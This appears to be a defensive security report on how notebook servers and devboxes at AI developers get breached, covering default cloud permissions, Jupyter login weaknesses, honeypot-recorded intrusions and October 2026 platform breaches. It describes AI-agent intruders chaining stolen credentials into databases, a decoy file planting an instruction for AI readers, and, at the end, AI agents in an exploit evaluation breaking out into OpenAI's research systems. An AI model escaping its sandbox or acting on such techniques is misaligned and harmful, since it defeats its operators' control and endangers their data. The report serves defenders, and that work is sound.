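Notebooks in Vertex AI Workbench, Google's managed notebook service, run under a service account. An administrator can create a dedicated account, but many notebooks use the Compute Engine default service account, which Google Cloud provides for virtual machines in a project. In Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments*, 77% of the organisations that had set up Workbench had at least one notebook using this account, which Tenable calls overprivileged. Google has traditionally given the account the Editor role, which allows changes to most resources in a project. In organisations created since May 2024, a default setting stops Google Cloud from granting that role automatically.

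Tenable sells cloud security software. Its figure counts organisations, not notebooks, so an organisation with one forgotten test notebook counts the same as one whose whole research staff uses the default. Still, notebooks and virtual machines can all share the account, which raises the same issue as SageMaker's quick-setup role.

Tenable (2025) reports a higher figure for SageMaker, where 91% of organisations had at least one notebook instance with root access enabled. Root access gives full control of the machine's operating system. It lets a user or an intruder switch off monitoring software on the machine, but it does not add permissions to the execution role.

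Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning ties its notebook machines more closely to individuals. Each machine, called a compute instance, normally belongs to one named user, and an administrator can attach a managed identity to it. A notebook's access to stored data depends on the permissions the customer has given that user or identity. Having one user per machine makes it easier to tell who did what, but if the user can read the team's checkpoints, code in the notebook may be able to read them too.

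Amazon's quick setup and Google's default account can both leave several people sharing one identity, while Microsoft's default starts with the individual user's identity. None of the three prevents a notebook from reaching checkpoints unless the customer restricts its permissions.

### The case for broad defaults

Providers have a serious argument for broad default permissions, because a new user who cannot read a dataset or start a job may not know which of several dozen permissions is missing. AWS says that writing a narrow policy takes time and expertise, and offers managed policies as a quick way to start. Since June 2026, SageMaker's quick setup has taken less than 20 seconds instead of more than two minutes, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now sets up in seconds* (2026). The setup also attaches an additional policy for customising models, so that users don't have to create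 roles before they experiment. AWS says this policy limits reading and writing mostly to buckets with "sagemaker" in their names, which suggests that a default can be convenient without covering all storage.

Narrower defaults cause failures. AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors* addresses customers whose training jobs fail even though they attached AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. One likely reason is that their data is in a bucket whose name doesn't contain a word the policy matches. The proper fix is to add permission for only that bucket. A researcher in a hurry can instead attach AmazonS3FullAccess, which fixes the error at once but restores the access that AWS removed from the quick setup. Aqua Security found that developers of open-source projects also choose convenience, often granting full access so that users don't have to select buckets.

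AWS recommends the most restricted policy that will do the job, and its *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker* tells customers who don't want to grant full access to create their own role. Amazon said in its reply to Palo Alto Networks that customers who follow its guidance can avoid the problems described. The same article says quick setup is not recommended for production use in enterprises.

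This advice is reasonable for a student with sample data in an otherwise empty account. It works less well for a team that starts with quick setup and later stores its checkpoints in the same account, because nothing in the setup forces the team to narrow the role.

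## How is a notebook server locked, and how many are left open?

Anyone who can run code in a notebook server gets the rights of its role, so the server's login protects every bucket and file that the role can access. Jupyter's login is reasonably strong with default settings on a laptop. Most problems begin when the server moves to a cluster, because the researcher's browser is then on a different machine and has to connect to the server over a network.

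### Address, token and password

By default, Jupyter accepts connections only on port 8888 of 127.0.0.1, or localhost, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. This keeps out everyone else on the network when Jupyter runs on a laptop, but many people share a cluster's login node, and any of them can connect to a server running there.

They would still need the token, a long random string that Jupyter generates at start-up and prints in the terminal as part of a web address. Opening that address logs the user in, and a browser cookie keeps them logged in. Users can set a password instead, but this turns the token off by default, so a password that is easy to guess makes the server less secure than it was with the token.

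Jupyter can also check whether a particular user may read files, change them or run code. That check is off by default, so anyone who logs in can do everything. Turning it on would do little to restrict people who need to run code because, according to the documentation, permission to use a kernel or a terminal is roughly equivalent to all the other permissions.

A token in a web address is easy to leak. If a Slurm job starts the server, the address normally goes into the job's output file, and any colleague who can read that file can log in until the job ends.

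Jupyter doesn't encrypt its traffic unless the user gives it a certificate. This is harmless on localhost, where the traffic never leaves the machine, but on a network an eavesdropper can read the token or password. A user can create a self-signed certificate with one command, but the browser shows a warning because it can't verify who made it. Thomas and colleagues, at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, consider this little better than no encryption, since an attacker could impersonate the notebook with another untrusted certificate and collect the password.

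### How people turn the protections off

A notebook server that listens only on localhost inside a container usually can't receive connections from outside the container, so people set it to listen on 0.0.0.0, which means all of the container's network addresses. Jupyter's own container example does this. The server still requires a token, but on a Kubernetes cluster without network policies, every other pod can now reach the login page. If somebody also publishes the port and the firewall allows it, anyone on the internet can reach it too.

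Two lines of configuration turn off the login by setting the token and the password to empty text. Jupyter advises against this unless another layer, such as a proxy with its own login, controls access. A platform with such a layer might turn off the notebook's login to spare its users a second one. But then anyone who reaches the notebook's port without going through the proxy gets a shell, so the notebook's safety depends on network rules that block other routes to the port.

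Other AI tools have weaker default protection than Jupyter. *InferD* (2026), which presents a system of decoy AI servers, describes a pattern in which developers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. Ray's dashboard has no login by design and, according to its documentation, relies on a firewall for protection. Ollama, a program for running language models, listens on localhost by default, but its documented set-up for several users makes it listen on every address. A researcher who starts one of these tools beside a password-protected notebook may add an open service to the same machine.

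An add-on can open a server to the network without the user choosing to. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-365* (June 2026) described a flaw in a Jupyter extension that shows a remote desktop in the browser. The extension was supposed to accept connections only from the current user on the same machine, but with TigerVNC, a common desktop server, it was also reachable over the network.

### Flaws in the notebook software

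Jupyter's developers also have to choose between convenience and security. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) examined 40,962 code changes in 156 repositories from the projects behind JupyterHub, Jupyter Server and JupyterLab (Jupyter's current browser interface). A keyword search narrowed these to 400 that seemed related to security. A language model matched 323 of them to a standard list of software weaknesses, and a manual check left 62.

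Nineteen of the 62 changes dealt with failures of a protection mechanism. Fourteen of those concerned cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send commands to the notebook server. Another 17 concerned access control, including one that added login checks to parts of an extension that had none.

As a side check, Jiang and colleagues collected 60 public vulnerability reports from 2015 to 2024. Most of those rated high or critical were also web or access-control flaws. Most of the 62 code changes fixed a flaw, but some relaxed a protection to make Jupyter easier to use alone, for example by suppressing warnings about missing encryption. Such a change is reasonable on a laptop but risky when somebody copies the same configuration to a public server. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many changes were of this kind, so the study doesn't show how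 common the trade-off is. The keyword search would also have missed any change whose description didn't mention security.

New flaws in 2026 let attackers bypass an enabled login. One of GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Jupyterlab/Help-Extension package* describes a malicious notebook file with a button that looks like a normal Jupyter control. One click sends the user's token to the attacker, who can then read files and open a terminal. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366* describes a similar theft through the Jupyter Server feature that converts notebooks to web pages. Jupyter Server 2.20.0 fixes that flaw. A long random token doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker steals the token rather than guessing it.

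AI agents add another way into a notebook server. Pluto Security found that jupyter-mcp-server, a program that connects AI assistants to notebooks, accepted some requests without a login. If a researcher opened a malicious website, the site could reach the program through DNS rebinding, in which a site changes the address behind its own domain name so that the visitor's browser sends requests to a local program. Listening only on localhost doesn't stop this, because the browser runs on the same machine.

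### Tunnels and the Satellite proxy

A researcher can leave a notebook on localhost and still use it from elsewhere through an SSH tunnel, which carries the browser's traffic inside an encrypted connection. Thomas and colleagues accept that this protects the traffic but found it awkward for people who are not computer scientists. The user has to find out which port the notebook is using and configure SSH to match, and needs a second tunnel through a login node if the browser can't reach the notebook's machine directly. Some firewalls also drop the connection after a minute or two without activity.

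JupyterHub would have solved much of this, but it needed access to users' home directories. The San Diego center's policy barred web services with administrator rights from a login node serving thousands of accounts. So the staff built Satellite, a proxy that sits between the public internet and the cluster and gives each notebook an encrypted web address.

Satellite works in two stages because a notebook on a busy cluster may not start for some time after the user requests it. In the first stage, a script on the login node requests a token from Satellite and then submits a batch job. Satellite responds to the token request by reserving a unique web address, which the user can open at once but which shows only a waiting page. In the second stage, the job starts, looks up the notebook's port, and sends the port and token to Satellite, which links the public address to that port on the machine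 running the job. The token only sets up the link, and the notebook still has its own login.

The public part of the connection uses a certificate that browsers trust, so the user sees no warning and an eavesdropper outside the cluster can't read the password. Each notebook has its own subdomain, which stops the browser from sending one notebook's cookies to another. Satellite accepts requests for new links only from inside the cluster and connects only to machines there. Each link expires after a set time, which must not exceed the cluster's time limit for batch jobs.

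Traffic between the proxy and the notebook is still unencrypted. Thomas and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because the same internal network already carries users' home directories without encryption. That is fair for their cluster, but an intruder who can monitor the network could collect notebook passwords as well as files. Satellite also doesn't stop someone inside the cluster from connecting directly to the notebook's port, and it doesn't reduce the notebook's rights once somebody has logged in.

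The center has run Satellite since autumn 2020, and more than 60 people used it in a summer course that year. Thomas and colleagues say users generally find it easy, but they were still planning to collect usage statistics when they wrote, so they could not show how many people had stopped using the insecure method.

### SSH keys and certificates for devboxes

A devbox usually has no web login, and its user connects by SSH with a key pair. The private key stays with the user, and the public key goes into a file on the devbox called authorized_keys. At login, the user's SSH program proves that it has the matching private key. Entries in authorized_keys don't expire by default, so a key added three years ago still works unless somebody has deleted it.

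Many people also store the private key without a passphrase, because entering one at every login is a nuisance. Anyone who copies the file can log in as its owner. An intruder who already has a shell can get back in without stealing a key, by adding their own public key to authorized_keys and connecting over SSH after the notebook has closed. If the home directory is on shared storage, the new key may work on every machine that mounts that directory.

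Short-lived certificates remove the need for a permanent list of keys. The user logs in to a central service, often with a second factor, and the service signs a certificate with the user's name and an expiry time, such as the end of the working day. The devbox accepts any valid certificate from that service. A stolen certificate soon stops working, and when somebody leaves the organisation, the service stops signing certificates for them.

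The SSH server normally checks a certificate's expiry time only at login, so open connections and programs the user left running continue after the certificate expires. If the devbox still accepts keys from authorized_keys, an intruder who adds a key there can log in without a certificate. Whoever controls the signing service can log in to every devbox that trusts it. Certificates also control only who can get in, so the devbox's own identity can still read the checkpoint bucket whether or not anybody has a valid certificate.

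Many organisations put a bastion host in front of their devboxes, a closely guarded machine that accepts SSH connections from outside and passes them on. The security team can then require a second factor, record connections and block users in one place. A researcher can bypass the bastion by opening a tunnel from the devbox to an outside relay, a feature that some code editors offer. An intruder who breaks in elsewhere may also be able to reach the bastion. One moved from a vulnerable Marimo notebook to an SSH bastion in eight seconds, according to *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026).

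### How many servers are open?

In late 2024, about 15,000 Jupyter servers were reachable from the internet, and about 150 of them, or 1%, let a visitor run commands. These figures come from Aqua Security's *Threat Actors Hijack Misconfigured Servers for Live Sports Streaming*, which drew on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The smaller number is the better measure of how many servers were left unprotected, because a reachable server may still require a login. The count is rough, though. CyberScoop's *Attackers are hijacking Jupyter notebooks to host illegal Champions League streams* describes the search behind it as cursory, some of the 150 may have been decoys, and the count would miss servers with easily guessed passwords.

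Newer figures measure other things. In Bitsight's 2026 *Project Jupyter Jupyterhub Global Footprint*, the counts and percentages by industry imply about 7,800 observations of JupyterHub, and the figures by country imply about 9,000. A later version of the page implies about 7,500 by industry. Bitsight, which sells security ratings, doesn't report how many of these require a login, which JupyterHub is largely designed to provide.

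More worryingly, Bitsight linked 4,988 observations to one known flaw from 2026, or between 55% and 64% of the total, depending on which total is used. Another 490 matched a flaw with a 2021 identifier, so some operators had probably gone years without an update. A match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw on that server, since some flaws require an existing account or a particular setting.

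Education accounts for about 20% of the observations by industry. This fits with the abstract of *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, which describes Jupyter as the main gateway between AI researchers and academic supercomputers. Technology companies account for 74%, but Bitsight warns that service providers are overrepresented because they own the addresses their customers use.

The count can depend heavily on the method. Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* lists only 61 observations of JupyterLab by industry, whereas Aqua Security's search found 15,000 Jupyter servers. The figures are two years apart and define the product differently, but a real fall of that size is unlikely, so the two scanners are probably detecting different things.

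Censys (2026), another company that scans the internet, reported that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, gives the underlying counts as 164,088 servers in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. About 43% of the July servers ran the automation tool n8n, so we can infer little about notebooks from the growth, although it does suggest that people are putting AI software on the internet faster than before.

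These scans miss the notebooks that matter most to an AI developer, because a large training cluster normally sits on a private network that outside scanners can't reach. A notebook without a login there would still be open to every employee, pod or intruder on that network. Scans are even less useful for devboxes, because a devbox's SSH port looks the same from outside as any other Linux machine's.

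### Attacks on open servers

Most public evidence about attacks on notebooks comes from honeypots, decoy servers that security companies leave open. Honeypots show what intruders try on an open server, but not how many real servers they take over.

Attackers who get into a notebook server usually want to use it to mine cryptocurrency. In an early campaign described in Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*, the attacker opened Jupyter's built-in terminal, looked around the machine and downloaded the attack program. Darktrace's *Qubitstrike* describes an intruder who checked the machine's processor and then tried to gain administrator access. The intruder had probably found the server through Shodan. The commands took 195 seconds, which suggests that a person typed them.

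In November 2024, Aqua Security found intruders using its open Jupyter decoys to copy live sports broadcasts. They installed the video program ffmpeg and used it to send a Champions League match from beIN Sports to a streaming site that pays for viewers. Aqua Security's automatic systems didn't class this as an attack, because ffmpeg is legitimate software. Its researchers noticed only when they compared newly installed programs with outgoing network traffic. A thief who copied a checkpoint with an ordinary file-transfer tool might be just as hard to spot.

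In March 2025, Cado Security's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* described a campaign that worked on Windows and Linux. The intruder's script tried the version for one system and then the other, and set up scheduled tasks to restart the miner. The miner came as an encrypted file from public code-hosting sites, including GitHub. Blocking those sites would have stopped this download, but researchers need them for their work.

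Koske, malware that Aqua Security reported in July 2025, was more elaborate. Its report, *AI-Generated Malware in Panda Image Hides Persistent Linux Threat*, blamed a "misconfigured" JupyterLab server but didn't say what was wrong with it. In *Koske malware*, a thread on Jupyter's discussion forum, someone who appears to be the report's author explained that the server was on the internet with no login.

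After getting in, the intruder downloaded panda pictures with program code added to the end of the image files. The code ran in memory, which makes it harder for antivirus software to find, and part of it hid the malware's files and processes from standard system tools. Koske could mine 18 cryptocurrencies, using processor or GPU versions depending on the hardware. If it couldn't reach the internet, it cleared the machine's firewall rules, changed its network settings and searched for a working proxy. Aqua Security suspects that a language model helped write Koske, because the code was unusually tidy and had long explanatory comments. This evidence isn't conclusive, since careful programmers write such code too.

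Koske also added itself to the user's shell start-up file, to scheduled tasks and to the services that start with the machine. Deleting an infected pod would normally remove the last two. But the shell start-up file is in the home directory, so on a cluster with shared home directories, Koske could start again when the researcher next opened a shell, even on a different machine.

Attackers also exploit known software flaws, which a login does not always block. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign that began in April 2026. Most of its victims appeared to run outdated versions of AI services such as Ollama and LiteLLM, a gateway to language models. The malware mined cryptocurrency on the infected servers and used them to search for more victims. Markovic doesn't mention notebooks, but a research machine that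 runs one of these services beside a notebook would be exposed to the same attack.

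## What do intruders do with a notebook shell?

In earlier attacks on open notebooks, intruders mostly wanted processors for mining cryptocurrency. In 2026, intruders who broke into Marimo, an open-source Python notebook, most often looked for passwords and keys. They used a flaw in Marimo's terminal, CVE-2026-39987. The terminal did not check whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could open a shell with the notebook's permissions. Version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw.

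Most of the evidence comes from Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that its researchers set up vulnerable Marimo servers as decoys on several cloud services within hours of the flaw's disclosure on 8 April, and recorded what intruders did there. The AWS keys on the servers were realistic fakes.

### The first day

The first attack on a decoy came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure. Nobody had published working attack code, but the public notice named the vulnerable part and explained the flaw. Since Sysdig set up the decoys only after the notice appeared, somebody may have attacked a real server sooner. Another 125 addresses probed the decoys in the first 12 hours without going further.

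The intruder first ran a nine-second test to confirm the flaw worked, then returned two minutes later to look around by hand. On a third visit, after a six-minute pause, they opened a settings file containing the AWS keys and searched for SSH keys. Sysdig's headline figure of "under 3 minutes" for the theft covers only this third visit. The intruder took about 13 minutes to get from first entry to stolen credentials, and more than half of that time was pauses between visits.

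The intruder installed no malware or miner. They returned over an hour later and read the same file again, which Sysdig interprets as a person working through a list of targets. Sysdig also suggests that attackers use AI to turn such notices into working attacks, but it recorded no evidence of that in this case.

Marimo's obscurity gave it little protection. It had about 20,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, while Langflow, an AI application builder that attackers had targeted before, had more than 145,000.

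### Passwords that led to databases

*CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) reports that Sysdig recorded 662 events from 11 addresses (12 in the article's timeline) from 11 to 14 April. The events were not all separate break-ins, and one address in Germany accounted for 195 of them, or nearly 30%.

Intruders most often read credentials from environment variables. The intruder in Germany first tried more than 15 ways to make the server open a connection back to their own machine. When none worked, they took a database address and password from the notebook's environment and used them to log in to a second system, a PostgreSQL database that was also a decoy. The session lasted over three hours, and they spent much of it in the shell.

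Another intruder, using several IP addresses in Hong Kong, found a password in the notebook's settings file and copied the contents of a Redis database, including an administrator's login session.

Only one intruder is known to have installed malware. The malware came from a Hugging Face page whose name imitated the code editor VS Code, and it had the same name as a real Kubernetes tool. Clark points out that scanners for malicious AI models would have missed it because the page hosted an ordinary program and no model.

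### An AI agent follows the keys

Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May, the first that Sysdig attributed to an AI agent. The intruder opened a shell on a Marimo notebook, began searching for credentials 30 seconds later and found two sets of cloud credentials. The agent used these to retrieve a private SSH key from AWS Secrets Manager, then logged in to a bastion host with the key. A file on the bastion contained the password for an internal PostgreSQL database, and the agent copied the database's contents.

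The agent used the Marimo flaw only for the first step. After that, each system held a credential for the next, so the agent could log in as if it were an authorised user.

Clark says the attack took less than an hour, but the timestamps in the article cover 69 minutes. The timeline shows no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the notebook session and the first use of a stolen key, although the text elsewhere mentions a gap of four minutes. The intruder then went from the first AWS request to the last database query in less than six minutes. Within one 22-second period, 12 requests to AWS came from 11 addresses, so an alarm for many requests from one address would probably have missed them.

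Clark argues from the commands that an AI agent was responsible. One block began with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". Many commands limited the length of their output and put markers between results, which makes the output easier for a program to read. The intruder also picked passwords out of one command's output and used them in the next.

Clark concedes that a well-written human script might have any one of the formatting habits, and he relies on their combination. He also argues that the intruder guessed that the database had a table named "credential", but this argument is weaker than he suggests, because the intruder had requested a list of tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there.

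There is fairly good evidence that a language model chose the commands on the bastion, but it is much less clear that the model ran the whole attack. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, reports that AI drove it entirely, whereas Clark claims this only for the steps after the break-in. A person could also have made a decision during the 48-minute gap. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, counts the case as an attack by an autonomous agent and writes that such an attacker "doesn't pause", which is hard to reconcile with Clark's timeline.

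### A Kubernetes token in the notebook

On 29 May, another AI-driven intruder used the same flaw but went after the machine and the cluster around the notebook. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (2026) attributes this partly to the notebook container's access to the control interface of Docker, the software that ran containers on that machine. Anyone who can use that interface can in effect control the machine, and the intruder used it to read the machine's password file and an SSH key.

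The container also held a token for its Kubernetes service account. An administrator had allowed that account to read secrets, so the agent could collect AWS keys, a database password and an OpenAI key. Clark describes this as the cluster's entire store of secrets, though the commands in the article read secrets from only one namespace.

This is the Marimo case most like an attack on a research cluster, where pods commonly carry such tokens. The agent could not have used the token to get any secrets if the service account had lacked permission to read them. Clark recommends withholding tokens from pods that don't need them and never giving an application container access to Docker. Researchers who build container images in their devboxes may dislike the second rule.

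### Eight seconds, after six hours

Sysdig reported in September that an intruder got from a Marimo notebook to a bastion host in eight seconds, apparently without AI. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), the intruder first connected at 12:52 and began the eight-second run more than six hours later, at 18:57. The whole session lasted nine hours and included more than 850 commands.

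According to Mascellino, the intruder spent about four hours writing and debugging tools, and stored eight scripts on the notebook server. A single command could then collect an AWS key, use it to fetch an SSH key from Secrets Manager and log in to the bastion. The eight seconds are therefore the running time of a finished script, and a defender watching the notebook would have had six hours to notice somebody building it.

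The AI agent in May took about four minutes to get from its first AWS request to the bastion, much longer than the human's script took over a similar stretch. But the agent had copied a database 69 minutes after its first connection, when the human would still have been writing code. Clark argues that AI's main advantage for attackers is that an agent can work out the steps for each new target as it goes, so an attack takes less work to prepare. Two cases are limited evidence, especially since no outsider knows how long the agent's operator spent building it.

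Part of Sysdig's evidence that the September intruder was human comes from a file its researchers had put in the decoy. The file contained an instruction for any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. Mascellino reports that every AI-driven intruder Sysdig had profiled exploiting this flaw repeated the marker, but the September intruder opened the file twice and never repeated it.

This reasoning is somewhat circular, because Sysdig had also used responses to hidden instructions as evidence that the 29 May intruder was an AI. An agent that ignored instructions in files might therefore be mistaken for a person. The hours of improvised debugging also suggest a human, but an agent can debug code too.

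AI-driven intruders used to be very rare. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran a decoy SSH server for about three months and found eight possible AI agents among 8.1 million hacking attempts. Sysdig reported two AI-driven intrusions through a single flaw in May 2026. These counts measure different things, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them, but an AI developer should now expect AI-driven intruders as well as conventional ones.

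MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that fast automated attacks are not new, since the WannaCry ransomware spread from machine to machine by itself in 2017. MalwareTech also rejects the claim that only AI can stop such attacks. An agent does differ from a worm, because it can change its plan when it finds something unexpected instead of repeating steps its author wrote. But the Marimo cases support MalwareTech's point about defence. The agent in May and the human in the September report both reached the bastion with an SSH key from Secrets Manager. Neither could have taken this route if the notebook's credentials had been unable to read that key, and Mascellino lists this restriction among Sysdig's recommendations.

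### How far the decoys can be trusted

In April, the notebooks, their AWS keys and the PostgreSQL database were decoys. Clark doesn't say who owned the notebook, AWS account, bastion or internal database in the 10 May case. Sysdig later said that every AI-driven intruder exploiting this flaw fell into its trap, which implies that the notebook was a decoy. The AWS account, bastion and database were probably decoys too, since Sysdig recorded the intruder's activity in AWS and its commands on the bastion, but they could also have belonged to a customer Sysdig was monitoring. The hidden instructions in the 29 May and September cases show that those notebooks were also decoys.

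If Sysdig built the whole environment, it also decided which credentials to leave in the notebook and where they would lead. The experiments show that intruders look for credentials almost at once and can use them to move through several systems, but not how many real notebooks contain credentials that allow this. In SentinelOne's tests of SageMaker, a notebook could read another team's secrets, which suggests that real accounts could also let intruders move between systems this way.

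Evidence from two other companies suggests that intruders' interest in credentials is not peculiar to Sysdig's decoys, although it does not concern notebooks. Sekoia ran a decoy server with Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and an intruder stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), from Microsoft, describes attacks on exposed AI services that involved both credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

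The number of real Marimo servers at risk from the internet was probably small. Endor Labs estimated that tens or perhaps hundreds might be exposed, and Bitsight's *CVE-2026-39987 Details* lists 29 observations. Like other internet scans, these counts leave out notebooks on private clusters. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws under active attack and gave federal agencies until 7 May to fix it, but the listing doesn't include a count of victims.

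Sysdig also has a commercial reason to emphasise speed. In August, it launched a product meant to help customers defend themselves "at the speed of AI-powered attacks" (Sysdig, 2026). Its published timestamps are more useful than its headlines and usually make the attacks look slower.

None of Sysdig's accounts describes an intruder looking for a model checkpoint. In the May and September cases, the intruder needed an AWS key and then an SSH key just to reach the bastion. On the researcher's devbox described earlier, the workload identity can read the checkpoint bucket, so an intruder with a shell there could start copying checkpoints without finding another credential.

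## What has happened when intruders or AI agents reached AI companies' research machines?

On 24 October 2026, an intruder got into development machines at Fireworks AI and ran a program there that exposed customers' data. Fireworks runs open AI models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. Its machines were in real use, unlike the Marimo notebooks, which were decoys. Companies publish much less about real break-ins than security firms publish about decoys, and Fireworks has disclosed very little about the machines.

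### Fireworks AI

Fireworks had two breaches that month and discovered the first on 6 October. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that somebody used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables from customers' model evaluation jobs. Customers had stored API keys and tokens in those variables. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

The second breach started at the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider was attacked on 23 October, according to Fireworks' updated bulletin of 9 November, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The next day, the intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' machines and "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day,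 according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bulletin. Since 25 October, Fireworks has seen no further successful intrusion into the systems that serve customers.

Someone who controls a cloud provider's systems may not need a user's login to enter a machine there, because they might be able to copy its disk or reset its keys. SSH certificates and a bastion host would do little to prevent this, because they control ordinary logins. Fireworks hasn't said whether the intruder worked this way or found a valid login at the provider.

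We also don't know what the machines could reach, beyond customer data of some kind. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed source who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The same report attributes to the first breach the theft of "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. 杨's summary lists similar data but doesn't specify which breach each type came from. So we can't tell whether the development machines could read model weights.

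The incomplete models could be checkpoints from unfinished training runs or partial copies of finished models, and Fireworks hasn't said which. Either way, an AI company has confirmed that an intruder reached customers' model weights, unlike in the Marimo cases.

Standing privilege on the development machines probably contributed to the second breach, although the attack on the provider came first. The intruder ran a workload and exposed customer data within a day. The simplest explanation is that the machines, or the identity the workload ran under, could already read that data. The intruder might instead have used credentials from the first breach, but Fireworks had begun containing that breach more than two weeks earlier.

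The company's repairs only weakly support the simpler explanation. 杨 reports that Fireworks withdrew excess permissions, restricted the network routes between systems and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra storage protection, but many companies would do the same after any serious breach. Fireworks has not said whether people kept sessions open on the machines. The term "development machines" suggests devboxes, but it could also cover servers that ran automated tests.

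Three customers have traced incidents to Fireworks. Uber says somebody used its vendor's valid credentials on 7 October to read driver's licence data from storage Uber had built for the vendor, and that its alerts never fired. That was 17 days before the intruder reached the development machines, so those machines can't have been the source. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of records from coding agents. Passwords in those records led to a tampered extension, which Cursor's servers distributed for about 11 hours on 29 October. The intruders also read AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a workplace software company, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026).

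The Cursor and Notion incidents could have come from either breach. David points out that no company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three. Fireworks has linked the early October attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, but Claims Journal reports that the company gave no information about who carried out the second attack.

### NVIDIA Brev

Brev, a service owned by NVIDIA, rents GPU devboxes to developers. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, published on 2 November, reports unauthorised activity on the platform from 4 to 20 October. NVIDIA warned affected customers that the intruder might have obtained information stored on the platform, including the SSH key that Brev sets up for a customer's machine. NVIDIA replaced the keys, updated the machines to match, and found no evidence that anyone had misused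 the keys.

NVIDIA has not said how the intruder got in, how many customers it notified, or whether the exposed keys were private keys. Replacing the keys suggests that they were, since nobody can log in with a public key alone.

There is no sign that standing privilege caused the breach of the platform. But with the stored keys, an intruder who breached Brev could also have entered many customers' devboxes. If an intruder copied a key on 4 October and NVIDIA replaced it on 20 October, the key would have worked for 16 days. A certificate that expired each evening would have worked for a day at most.

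NVIDIA found no misuse, but it could have missed some. A login with a stolen key looks much like the customer's own, and NVIDIA may have no record of what happened inside the customer's machine afterwards. Replacing the key also wouldn't remove a second key that an intruder had added while the first one worked. A customer who kept checkpoints or cloud credentials on a Brev machine in October would be wise to replace any credentials and check the machine for unfamiliar keys.

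### Lightning AI and the other October breaches

Lightning AI, which sells cloud workspaces for developing and training models, disclosed a breach on 15 October. Read and McCarthy (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, report in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* that Lightning AI attributes the breach to credential access.

The term "credential access" doesn't show what part, if any, notebooks or devboxes played in this breach. The intruder could have taken a key from a customer's workspace, an employee's laptop or an automated build system. Attackers had already hit Lightning in an earlier campaign that spread through software packages. The October intruders could have used a credential stolen then, but Read and McCarthy don't claim that they did.

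Read and McCarthy counted nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, including Fireworks and Lightning. They added Brev and two others in early November. Most of these companies had released few technical details. Those that named a cause gave different ones:

| Company | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| Fireworks (first breach), Zeabur, Lightning AI | Access to credentials |
| Railway | Privilege escalation in its build systems (preliminary) |
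| Warp | A supplier it depended on |
| OpenCode | An old system |

According to Read and McCarthy, the public reports all describe intruders searching for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. The incidents share no common software flaw. Researchers keep the same kind of variables in their sessions, and the intruders in the Marimo decoys looked for them too. However, most of the October companies host or build software for other people, so the list is poor evidence about research clusters.

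Some of the stolen keys stayed useful long after the break-ins. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen keys for Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for customers, back to one of the breached companies, which they don't name. Somebody tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For days afterwards, a small program made between 14 and 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked.

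Four days after the first test, somebody began using one of the keys heavily. They made about 800,000 requests in thirty hours, about 90% of which succeeded, before the key's owner stopped them. The key had therefore worked for the thief for more than five days, and shutting down the machine that had stored it would not have stopped the requests.

This trade also helps explain why intruders take keys before anything else. A thief can sell access to a model within hours. Greig cites Google's security researchers, who saw such thefts lead to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. A stolen checkpoint may be worth far more, but the thief has to recognise it, copy a very large file and find a buyer who can run it.

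### AI agents on OpenAI's research machines

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents broke into the company's research systems from inside. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent had an interactive environment, a container where it ran commands using tools such as a shell and Python.

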